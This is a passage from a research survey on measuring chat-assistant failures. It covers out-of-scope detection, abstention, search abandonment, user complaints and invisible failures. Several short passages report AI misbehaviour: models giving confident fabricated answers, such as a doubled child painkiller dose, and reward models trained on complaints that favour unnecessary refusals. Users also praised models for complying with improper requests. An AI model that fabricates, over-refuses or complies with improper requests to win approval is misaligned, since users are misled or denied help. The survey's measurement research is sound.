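To measure how often this happens, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built the dataset now known as CLINC150, which they describe in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 22,500 requests that paid online workers wrote for 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking whether rice is still safe to eat after three days in the fridge. Another 1,200 requests are out of scope, meaning that a user might reasonably make them but they fit none of the intents. Larson and colleagues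 collected some of these from workers who were asked to write a request for one intent but wrote something that matched none of the 150.

The best classifiers assigned about 96% of in-scope requests to the right intent, but they were far worse at recognising out-of-scope requests, the ones nobody had planned for. BERT, a leading language model at the time, recognised only 52% of these when it used a confidence threshold, and the best result from any method was 66%. A pool built with such a threshold would have missed about half of the out-of-scope requests.

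*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, June 2026) reported much better results on the same 1,000 out-of-scope test requests. In its system, several language models read samples of the requests, propose categories, and check and revise them. Another model then assigns each request to a category or marks it as out of scope. The system caught 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly excluded 96 of the 4,500 others. The tasks differ, however, because the 2019 classifiers learned the 150 intents from labelled examples, while the newer system worked out its own categories from the requests.

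That gives a recall of 89% and a precision of 90% (891 out of 987). Precision would be lower for a live assistant where out-of-scope requests are rarer. If they made up 2% of 100,000 requests and the error rates stayed the same, the system would catch 1,782 of the 2,000 and wrongly flag about 2,090 other requests as out of scope, so more than half of the apparent gaps would be requests the assistant could handle.

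Some errors came from the category descriptions. A request to unfreeze a bank account was classified as out of scope because the relevant category covered only questions about why an account was blocked. A request for a credit card's cashback rate went into a category about the user's rewards balance. The human labels had mistakes too. One request for the day's weather forecast was labeled out of scope, although the 150 intents include the weather.

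In another run of the same method, the system put 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests into ordinary categories. It had created new categories, such as general knowledge and household advice, from recurring themes among these requests. This lowers its benchmark score but might help an analyst looking for gaps, as long as someone checks the new categories against what the assistant can do.

### When a chat model has no answer

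A general chat model has no fixed list of intents and no catalogue in which to find zero matches. It can produce a reply to nearly anything, including questions that nobody can answer. The nearest equivalents of an empty result are four kinds of reply, and they differ a good deal in how easily a developer can count them:

- **An admission of ignorance.** The model replies that it does not know or cannot be sure. An AI judge can find most of these from the text alone. It has to tell a real admission from a routine caution attached to a full answer.
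- **A statement that a tool is missing.** The model replies that it cannot open a link or see live prices, for example. A developer can count these and also check them against the record of which tools were available, since a model may be wrong about what it can do.
- **A refusal.** The wording is usually plain enough to count, but the total mixes refusals that the developer wants with over-refusals.
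- **A fabricated answer.** Nothing in the text need distinguish it from a correct one. Someone has to know the answer already or look it up.

Researchers call a model's decision not to answer abstention, a term that covers the first kind and some of the second and third. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that lacked a good answer, for instance because the answer was unknown, the question left out necessary details, or it assumed something false. An AI judge decided whether each reply abstained. Models often answered anyway, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made them abstain 24% less on average. When a log shows that a model declined such a question, the response was arguably correct, just as a catalogue is correct to return nothing for a book that does not exist.

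The number of abstentions also depends on how readily a model abstains. OpenAI published results in 2025 for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions with known answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered nearly the same share of questions correctly. A developer who counted only admissions of ignorance would find about fifty times as many gaps in the second model as in the first. The developer would find almost none in the first, even though it answered three questions in four incorrectly. The librarians in Hernon and McClure's test likewise gave wrong information about three times as often as they said "don't know".

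SimpleQA can reveal wrong answers because its questions come with correct answers. Conversations with users have no answer key, so a developer who wants to count fabrications has to check claims against an outside source. An AI judge can look up some facts, but not the terms of a user's lease.

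## Abandoned queries and what they do and do not show

Even without an answer key, an analyst can look at what people did after they got a response. One of the oldest signals of this kind in web search is abandonment, which means ending a search without clicking on anything. In a conversation, it means leaving without sending another message. Abandonment does not prove that a search failed, though someone who opened none of the results may have found nothing worth opening. Search companies long treated it as a bad sign and tried to reduce it.

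Some researchers still treat abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI agents from records of their conversations, lists a user abruptly ending a session as a high-confidence sign, in the same group as a thumbs-down.

### Searches that the results page answered

The best-known objection to treating every abandoned query as a failure comes from Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They worked at Google, whose results pages had begun to show weather reports, share prices and business addresses directly, so a person could read the answer and leave without clicking. Li and colleagues called this good abandonment, as opposed to bad abandonment, in which the person leaves without what they wanted.

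They sampled 3,600 queries from one week in autumn 2008 that no click or further query had followed within 24 hours. For each one, they judged whether an ideal results page could have met the need by itself. It could for "1 USD in GBP", but not for "free ringtones", because that person wanted a download. The table shows the share of abandoned queries that a results page could have answered:

| | Phone | Computer |
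|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits on good abandonment. Li and colleagues found that the pages Google returned had clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) gives the resulting share of all abandoned queries in the United States as 36% on phones and 14.3% on computers. So in 2008 the pessimistic reading was probably still right for most abandoned searches on computers, but it was much less reliable on phones, where opening a web page was slow.

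The three Google researchers classified queries by their own rules, without asking the users what they wanted. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched on a phone for the name of one of the teams, IUPUI. The results page gave the university's full name, which was all the researcher wanted to know, but the rules would have classified this query as one that needed a click.

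Later studies asked the users themselves. In *Why Don't You Click*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) showed search results one at a time to 18 students in a laboratory. The students left about 86% of the results unopened but rated more than half of those at least somewhat useful. The researchers had picked queries that people could often answer without a click. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) reports a study that asked people why they were abandoning a search at the moment they did so. One in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Some people stop because they are interrupted, for example, and counting those exits as either good or bad would be a mistake.

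*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the machine-written summary Google now adds to some results pages, and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for individual habits, but the study was not an experiment, so it can't establish that the summaries caused the differences. Even if the summaries did cause people to leave, the figures don't show whether those people had a correct answer, a wrong one they believed, or no answer.

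Clicks have also become harder to interpret. In ordinary web search, a long stay on a page the user clicked on is usually treated as a sign that the search engine did well. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that when there is an AI summary, a long stay may mean that the summary left something out and the user had to look elsewhere. It may also mean that the summary was good and made the user curious about a related topic.

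### Microsoft's Session Success Rate

Microsoft has tried to distinguish good abandonment from bad on a large scale. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Session Success Rate, a measure the company uses to compare versions of its search engine.

The researchers counted a session as over once the user had been inactive for 30 minutes. They grouped the sessions by device, length and how common the queries were, and sampled at random within each group. They oversampled phone sessions and sessions with several queries because these are harder to interpret. Trained judges reviewed the queries, clicks and reading times and watched a video recording of each session before deciding which queries and sessions had succeeded. Every query and every session got at least two judgments.

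A query counts as abandoned in this study if it received no click, even if the user then searched again, so the term covers more than it did for Li and colleagues. The judges' verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict | Abandoned | Clicked | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 887 (46.8%) | 325 (6.5%) | 1,212 (17.6%) |
| Succeeded | 1,008 (53.2%) | 4,684 (93.5%) | 5,692 (82.4%) |
| Number of queries | 1,895 | 5,009 | 6,904 |

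The sample over-represents difficult sessions, so these percentages don't describe Microsoft's traffic as a whole. They can still show how a rule performs on this set of queries.

Suppose an analyst labels every abandoned query a failure and every clicked query a success. Of the 1,895 queries flagged as failures, 887 really failed, a precision of 47%. The analyst finds 887 of the 1,212 failures, a recall of 73%, and misses the 325 that involved a click. Abandonment is some evidence of failure, since users abandoned 73% of the failed queries but only 18% of the successful ones (1,008 of 5,692), so it multiplies the odds of failure by about four. But failures were uncommon to begin with, so an abandoned query was still slightly more likely to have succeeded than failed.

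Hwang and colleagues trained a model to do better, using signals that the search engine can record for everyone. It treats clicked and abandoned queries separately:

- After a click, a long stay on the opened page counts towards success. A short stay followed by signs of further difficulty counts towards failure.
- After an abandonment, time spent on the results page counts towards success if the user did not scroll far down and did not follow up with a query that suggests difficulty.

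A session's score is the share of its queries that the model predicts were successful. A session with two failed queries and then a successful one therefore scores one third, even though the user may have left with what they needed. Averaging still matched the judges' verdicts on sessions better than checking whether any query, or the last one, had succeeded.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Over all queries, the model scores 0.75. The crude rule does slightly better, identifying 82% of successes and 73% of failures, for an average of 0.78. Hwang and colleagues reject it as a baseline because it treats all abandoned queries alike, while the model is meant to distinguish the successes from the failures among them. On abandoned queries alone, the model scores 0.68, compared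 with 0.45 for an earlier rule, which is worse than guessing.

An accuracy of 0.68 is too low to establish whether a particular abandoned query failed. If the model is equally accurate on successes and failures, it will correctly flag about 603 of the 887 failed abandonments and wrongly flag about 323 of the 1,008 successful ones, so roughly a third of the flagged queries would be successes. An analyst could use the flags to decide which queries to read first, but not as a list of failures.

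The model is more useful for comparing large groups. Suppose a new version of the search engine reduces the true failure rate among abandoned queries from 47% to 42%. With the same error rates, the share that the model flags would fall from 48.9% to 47.1%. The measured change is only about a third of the real one, but it would be detectable with enough traffic. This works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. A redesign that moves the answer further down the page makes people scroll more even when they are satisfied, and the model might classify the extra scrolling as failure. Microsoft doesn't use the measure when a change affects whether the software can record the necessary signals.

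As a check, Hwang and colleagues looked at 12 experiments that had significantly changed the number of sessions per user, a measure roughly equivalent to Durrance's question about whether people would come back. Session Success Rate moved significantly in the same direction in seven experiments, did not change significantly in four, and moved in the opposite direction in one. In a separate test of a new ranking model, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment declined, so the team investigated further before releasing a change it might otherwise have released.

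The judges never spoke to the searchers. They saw only the session, so if a person read a wrong answer and left looking satisfied, a judge who didn't check the answer would probably have recorded a success.

### Reading an exit in context

Whether the person searched again is often the most informative context for an abandoned query, but not searching again doesn't prove that the search succeeded. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues had 60 people carry out short search tasks on a phone, such as finding a celebrity's hair colour, and rate their satisfaction. When the researchers assumed that every query with neither a click nor a reformulation had succeeded, they were right for only 45% of those queries.

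The study's best classifier, which added scrolling and reading times, correctly classified 75% of the abandoned queries, compared with 68% if all of them had been labelled failures. The study probably exaggerates the value of reformulation as a sign of failure. People rated whole tasks, and the researchers labelled every query before the last one as unsatisfactory, so a reformulated query was likely to count as a failure by definition.

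Time on the page means little by itself, because users who read slowly and users who are lost can both stay a long time. Williams and colleagues found no significant correlation between total time on the results page and satisfaction. In *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) studied 107 abandoned queries. They classed 77 as good and 30 as bad, based on whether users had noticed an information panel and found it useful. Users had spent about the same time on the page in both groups. Knowing what users were looking at helps somewhat. In the phone study, satisfaction rose slightly with time spent on a direct answer and fell slightly with the amount of scrolling.

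A long session is similarly ambiguous. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes people who struggle to find something specific from people who are learning about new aspects of a broad topic, though both enter many queries. In one example of struggling, a person asked in several ways whether tax software has to be bought again every year. In an example of exploring, someone moved from career advice to employment articles to what a résumé is.

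The researchers took 3,000 sessions from Microsoft's Bing, each with at least three different queries on one subject, and paid online workers to label them. The workers labelled 36% as struggling, 40% as exploring, and 23% as exploring with some struggle. Struggling sessions averaged 4.36 queries and exploring sessions averaged 4.50, so counting queries does not separate the two groups.

The wording of the queries in a session helps distinguish struggling users from exploring ones. Hassan and colleagues compared each query with the first one in the session by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two together, also matching misspellings and near-synonyms. If "notice period lease" is followed by "notice period fixed lease", the similarity is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If "moving van prices" follows, it is zero. Struggling users' later queries stayed closer to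 the first than exploring users' did. A classifier that used the wording, clicks and other features of the whole session agreed with the workers' labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always choosing the more common label.

People who struggle with a search often still succeed. The workers judged nearly half of the struggling sessions successful, compared with more than three-quarters of the exploring sessions. They judged only a little over 15% of the struggling sessions outright failures, and the rest partly successful. In struggling sessions, people spent much of their reading time on pages they opened after the last query, which suggests that many stopped because they had finally found what they wanted. A person can also fail without struggling, by trying once and giving up.

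### Three silent exits from a chat

In web search, abandonment carries some information because people often do something else, namely click. A chat assistant gives its answer in the conversation, and the user normally has nothing to click. Nearly every conversation ends with an answer followed by silence. In Potts and Sudhof's sample of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, 63% contained only one message from the user. If successes and failures both end in silence almost every time, silence multiplies the odds of failure by about one, compared with four in Microsoft's sample, and an analyst learns nothing from it. *TRACE* counts only abrupt endings, but it's hard to see what would make an ending abrupt after one question and one answer. (Potts and Sudhof have a category for abrupt, unexplained exits, the "walkaway", but they apply it only to conversations they have already judged to have failed.)

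An abandoned conversation is more informative when the analyst knows what the person was supposed to reach. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, counts a conversation as abandoned if the student stops responding before reaching the goal. A general assistant rarely has such a goal on record. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people wanted help buying something, and 49 had no later message about the purchase. Tannenbaum recorded their outcomes as "not observed", which seems right. A marketing company selected the conversations, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

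A user who asks an assistant for a pancake recipe without eggs, gets a good one and leaves to cook is an example of good abandonment, much like someone who reads the weather on a search results page and leaves without clicking a link. If the user asked a follow-up about using oat milk, they would probably be exploring, so it would be a mistake to treat the longer conversation as a worse one.

In the second conversation, a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child. The assistant confidently states twice the safe dose, and the parent believes it and leaves. The record looks like that of the recipe conversation, with one clear question, one fluent answer and no complaint. Data on scrolling and reading time would not reveal the error, because the parent reads the answer just as they would read a correct one. Someone has to check the dose to find the failure, because a model trained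 on people's behaviour would probably score the conversation as a success, and the parent might too if asked to rate it.

The third person, trying to fix a program, pastes in an error message, tries the assistant's correction, and pastes in the same error again. After the third correction they write nothing more. This exit looks worse than the other two because the earlier messages keep returning to the same problem. But the third correction may have worked, and a programmer whose code runs has little reason to report it. If the person had given up after the first correction, the record would contain one request and one plausible answer, as in the other two cases. An analyst could run the corrected code to see whether the error is gone, provided the conversation includes enough of the program.

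## Complaints, corrections and rephrasings as signs of failure

Users who stay in a conversation after a bad answer often write something that shows it was bad, and sometimes they explain what was wrong. For example, a programmer who keeps pasting in the same error message provides more evidence of failure than one who leaves after a single answer. Developers can search for such messages, but satisfied users write messages that look much the same.

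### Ratings and remarks

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives through a control made for the purpose, such as a thumbs-down button. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction read from what the user says or does next. In this sense even a blunt "that's wrong" is implicit, because the user is trying to get a better answer rather than to grade the last one. (Some researchers call such remarks explicit because the criticism is in plain words.)

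A thumbs-down is easy to count, but it doesn't show what went wrong, and the people who press the button may not resemble those who don't. Earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also suggests that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied.

Mahato, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring User Dissatisfaction*, considered it impractical to rely on ratings alone for a smartphone assistant. They built a system that finds conversations with signs of dissatisfaction, sorts them by cause and generates new training examples from them. The share of tasks the assistant completed rose from 83.1% to 92.6% between June 2022 and March 2024, though other changes during that period may have contributed.

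Satisfaction classifiers and direct user feedback can agree on broad comparisons. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, as quoted by National Review, messages asking for information or advice scored higher for quality on both measures.

### Four kinds of negative feedback

Most current work uses a set of categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. There are four kinds of negative feedback, plus praise. The examples here are invented:

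| Kind | After a bad answer | Harmless message that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A tenant asks how much notice to give, gets a definition of "notice", and writes "How many days before I leave must I tell my landlord?" | After a good answer: "How many days before a rent rise must my landlord tell me?" |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong." | "That's so wrong!", about a landlord's behaviour that the assistant has just described |
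| Correcting an error | "No, I said two months, not one." | "Actually, make it two months, not one", from a user who has changed their mind |
| Asking for clarification | "Does that apply to fixed-term leases?", from a user who had asked about one | The same question from a user who had not mentioned the type of lease and is simply curious |

In each row, the analyst needs the earlier messages to tell the two apart, and sometimes those are not enough. People often change what they want without saying so. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that language models frequently mistake such changes for ordinary conversation. Questions like "are you sure?" are also ambiguous, because a careful user may check an answer without thinking it wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) therefore labels checking separately from challenging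 and accepting. The labels cover only checks made by asking the assistant, so a user who looked the answer up elsewhere may appear to have simply accepted it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 300 conversations from LMSYS, a public collection of chats with various models. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback. They counted 37 rephrasings, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction, 24 requests for clarification and 9 instances of praise. It makes sense that praise was rare, since it doesn't get the user a better answer the way a correction can.

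All of these conversations had at least two user messages, but only about a third of the million conversations in the full collection did. Even users who keep talking may not point out errors. In a chatbot dataset from 2019, a sample of 100 conversations contained 48 marked errors but only 11 instances of feedback.

A correction is more useful than a bare complaint. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers and asked a small model to fix them. The model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

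### Paraphrases as corrections in voice assistants

Voice assistants gave companies an early reason to look for rephrasings. When Amazon's Alexa misunderstood a request, people often rephrased it, and the second attempt might work. *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations* (Falke, Boese and colleagues, 2020) describes MARUPA, a system at Amazon that treated the successful attempt as a correction of the failed one and turned such pairs into training examples without anyone labelling them by hand.

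In their example, a user who wants to hear a song says "the weekend blind uh lights please", and the assistant turns on the lights. The user later says "play blinding lights by the weekend", and the song starts. MARUPA handles such a case in five steps:

1. It looks for two different requests from the same interaction, no more than 30 seconds apart.
2. A language model checks that they mean the same thing. Similar wording is not enough, because "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6" differ by one character and are separate requests.
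3. Another classifier checks that the assistant misunderstood the earlier request and understood the later one.
4. The system copies the successful interpretation onto the failed request, matching the words where it can, so that "the weekend" now counts as an artist.
5. It keeps the new example only if the same failed request turned up at least ten times and received the same interpretation in at least 80% of cases.

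Falke and colleagues added about 70,000 such examples in German, 71,000 in Italian and 2,000 in Hindi. The overall error rate hardly changed in German or Italian. Errors fell by almost 3% for one group of rare German requests but rose slightly for the rarest. In Hindi, which the assistant had supported for only six months, errors rose by about 0.5% overall.

The classifier in the third step relied mostly on status codes from the software that tried to carry out the request. It did not use the user's reaction, because adding the next utterance brought no improvement. It worked less well in languages that the assistant had supported for longer. In Hindi it found 82% of the misunderstandings with a precision of 92%, while in English, after five years, it found 55% with a precision of 77%. Falke and colleagues took this as a sign that the failures easiest to detect are also the first to be fixed.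 The remaining failures of chat assistants will probably also get harder to find as their models improve.

Chat assistants also offer fewer technical signs of failure than voice assistants. *TRACE* uses error reports from tools, along with repetition, negative sentiment (which can also point to misalignment) and changes of subject. But a wrong paragraph about a lease produces no error code, and nothing confirms that the second answer was right as clearly as a song starting to play does for a voice assistant. Even with a voice assistant, a rephrasing may have nothing to do with the system. *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems*, by Wang, Gupta and colleagues, points out that users also repeat themselves after their own slips of the tongue.

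### What comes before a complaint

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, whose users mostly came to compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70 (where 0 means chance agreement) and fell to 0.60 when they had to choose among all the categories.

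One study found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result using WildChat data. An AI judge labelled 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the papers define feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, because it implies that the first plot was not quite what the user wanted. Peng and colleagues told their judge to accept only strong, explicit evidence and to treat a plain follow-up question as neutral. A developer could therefore report a feedback rate of 18% or of more than 50% for similar conversations.

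Liu and colleagues also asked whether people were complaining about refusals rather than bad answers. From each of two collections, LMSYS and WildChat, they sampled 1,000 replies that drew complaints, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. A developer looking for over-refusal would therefore do better to search for refusals directly than to look through complaints.

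Some complaints seem to follow from vague requests. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints scored 0.22 for specificity, compared with 0.31 for random requests, but there was no difference in WildChat.

Praise was a doubtful sign of a good answer. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others, and the researchers found examples of users praising a model for complying with improper requests. Training a model to produce more of what users praise would partly reward this compliance.

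### How well detectors work

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find feedback in whole conversations, giving it instructions and examples. Its precision was 61% and its recall 36%. Their published counts imply that about 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have had a precision of about 67%, higher than the model's.

When the model also had to separate complaints from praise, its precision for complaints was 30% and its recall 58%. Working back from the published rates, roughly a quarter of the messages in this test were complaints, so the precision was again not much better than chance. (The two tests evidently counted feedback differently.)

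The 2024 detector from Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Some of its errors were debatable. For example, one user asked how a model worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector labeled the second question a request for clarification, while the researchers labeled it a new question. Without the list of categories, the model behind the detector flagged 693 passages, none of which matched the researchers' labels. The model's own confidence ratings did not help either, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of what it flagged.

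In all these tests, someone other than the user decided what counted as feedback. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The English data has 107 conversations with 824 user messages. The detectors had to pick out the 147 messages (17.8%) that came straight after a marked answer.

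The researchers scored each detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as it goes from flagging only the likeliest cases to flagging everything. Random flagging scores 17.8%. The best detector, a small model trained on part of the data, scored about 33%, while GPT-5.1, without that training, scored about 26%. The small model reached 32% from the assistant's answer alone, so adding the user's reply barely helped. The reply helped GPT-5.1 more, raising its score from 20% to 26%.

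It can be hard to tell from a user's next message whether the previous answer failed. One user asked for "5 more" unusual uses for a brick, which looks like enthusiasm, but had marked the previous list as dissatisfying. In a smaller Japanese dataset, a user replied, in translation, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." This is a clear correction, but the user had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

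A better language model might read such messages more accurately, but it could not detect dissatisfaction that users did not show. The scores are also uncertain by several percentage points because the dataset is small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. The pattern in English did not clearly carry over to Polish, Spanish or Japanese, which had between 6 and 26 conversations each.

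Bad replies are much easier to detect when users spell out what was wrong. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), giving a classifier the user's next message raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95% on data where users had to write feedback after a bad reply. On data from a deployed chatbot, where feedback was optional, a related score rose only from 65 to 71. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's labels by hand and found the judge reliable on openly positive and negative messages, although they give no exact figure.

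Developers can currently expect to find most open criticism, but only perhaps one in three or four messages found by a search for dissatisfaction in general will indicate it, compared with about one in six messages picked at random. Like Microsoft's predictions for abandoned queries, such search results are accurate enough for choosing what to read first, but not for deciding whether a particular user was dissatisfied or for counting how many were.

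### When the complaint is mistaken or personal

Even when a detector correctly identifies a complaint, the answer may have been fine. Peng and colleagues sorted follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the neutral ones. They used the remaining instances, about 186,000, to train a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to score higher. Some of the complaints came from users whose harmful requests a model had rightly refused. The researchers used an AI judge to look for these cases and corrected about 572 of them.

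The corrections made up only 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. On a test with harmful requests, the reward model preferred a refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, where a helpful answer was the right choice, it preferred that answer 72% of the time with the corrections and 97% without them. The corrections seem to have made the reward model better at recognising justified refusals but also more likely to favour unnecessary ones.

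Some of the 186,000 labels also reflect the judge's assessment of the answer rather than the user's feedback. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the judge to label a poor answer as a rejection and a good one as positive engagement.

A complaint can also be justified for one user and irrelevant to others. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an AI judge decided that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them. One complaint that it judged specific to the user came from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan. The assistant could not have known this, and a developer who treated the complaint as a general failure might make the assistant give everyone vegan recipes.

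### Whether complaints help to improve answers

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once from scratch. A reward model then compared the two versions. Even when the reward model was also given the complaint, it rated the version written with the complaint higher in only 48% of cases from LMSYS and 44% from WildChat.

Training smaller models on the rewritten answers gave mixed results. After training on answers that used WildChat complaints, one model, Vicuna, improved from 6.09 to 6.86 out of 10 on a test with short questions but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on a test with longer, harder requests. Training on answers written from scratch to random requests raised both of Vicuna's original scores, to 6.19 and 28.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer requests already stated what the user wanted, so a model that had learned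 to guess at unstated wishes followed those requests less closely.

Peng and colleagues had more success with a different method, using their reward model to train a version of Meta's Llama model. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Errors in individual labels matter less here because the reward model learns from many thousands of labels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think complaints looked unhelpful in the earlier work because AI judges are bad at recognising the improvement. In real conversations, showing a model the complaint raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When the large model fixed a problem only if shown the complaint, an AI judge preferred that response to the one written without the complaint just 34% of the time.

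These figures are shaky because another AI judgement determined what counted as fixed, and its agreement with a human on the real conversations was only 0.24. The evidence from answers with inserted errors is stronger, since the researchers knew what the error was and agreement with a human was 0.81. In that test, the complaint raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. When only the version written with the complaint had removed the error, the judge preferred that version in 55% of cases. A developer who let such a judge choose between the two would often keep an answer that still contained the error the user had pointed out.

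## Failures the user never signals

Complaints and corrections can reveal only the failures that a user chose to mention. An invisible failure is a failed interaction in which the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. The user may have noticed the problem and not bothered to mention it, or may never have noticed it, like a parent who was given a painkiller dose that was double the safe amount and believed it. The log looks the same in both cases. Asking users how the conversation went would uncover only the problems they had noticed.

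Potts and Sudhof estimated that invisible failures made up 79% of all failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. That figure depends heavily on which conversations they included and on what their AI judges counted as a failure.

### How AI judges labelled the conversations

The conversations came from WildChat and took place between April 2023 and May 2024. Potts and Sudhof started with the 478,498 in English. They removed those in which the assistant refused immediately and nothing else happened, and those that WildChat had labeled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They then drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

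In the first stage of labelling, three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) read each conversation and tagged it from a list of 63 signals. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as a factual error or a missed intention, and 13 concerned the user, such as a correction or a sign of frustration. In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6 read a short report of the tags, not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation had failed, whether the user had reacted, and what type of failure it was.

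Potts and Sudhof chose this indirect method because it made the judges agree more often. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict 86% of the time when they read the conversations directly and 94% of the time when they read only the reports. Their agreement score rose from 0.62 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges both the report and the conversation lowered the score to 0.77.

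| Verdict | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

In a mixed failure, the user reacts to one problem and misses another. A system relying on overt signs could catch up to 21% of failures, not just the 12% that Potts and Sudhof warn of, because users also react in mixed failures, though only to part of what went wrong.

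The most common type of invisible failure was an unexplained exit, in which the user stopped writing before the assistant had resolved the request. In another common type, the assistant answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, but the answer was plausible enough that the user let it pass. In a third type, the assistant confidently stated something false and the user accepted it. A conversation could have more than one type of failure.

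In one example, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. When asked more questions, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asked which city had the most homicides, and ChatGPT answered Chicago without acknowledging the contradiction. The judge recorded a confident error and a contradiction. The user never complained, though the last question may have been a polite way of pointing out the mistake.

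### The same prompts with newer models

These conversations took place when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the failures might have been specific to old models. In the first version of their paper, Potts and Sudhof addressed this by having Claude Opus review about 1,000 of the failures. Opus attributed 58% mainly to how the model behaved in the exchange, such as guessing what the user meant instead of asking. It attributed another 33% about equally to this behavior and to a lack of ability, which brings the share involving the interaction to 91%. Opus also predicted that 94% of the problems would probably persist in a much more capable model.

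The later version replaces this analysis with an experiment. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models answer the same messages. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models failed less than 10% of the time. More than three-quarters of the failures had gone, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% prediction. (The prediction concerned the models' underlying habits, which might persist and simply cause fewer failures.)

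Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the users had written their only message before the new answers existed and could not react to them. The experiment is decent evidence that failures have become rarer, but it cannot show how often users say so when a current model fails them.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labelling may have worked well partly because the judges were much more capable than the models they were judging. In the experiment, Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of its contemporaries. If it gets a fact wrong because it lacks the correct information, it will probably miss the error when it grades the answer.

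### How much of the 79% holds up

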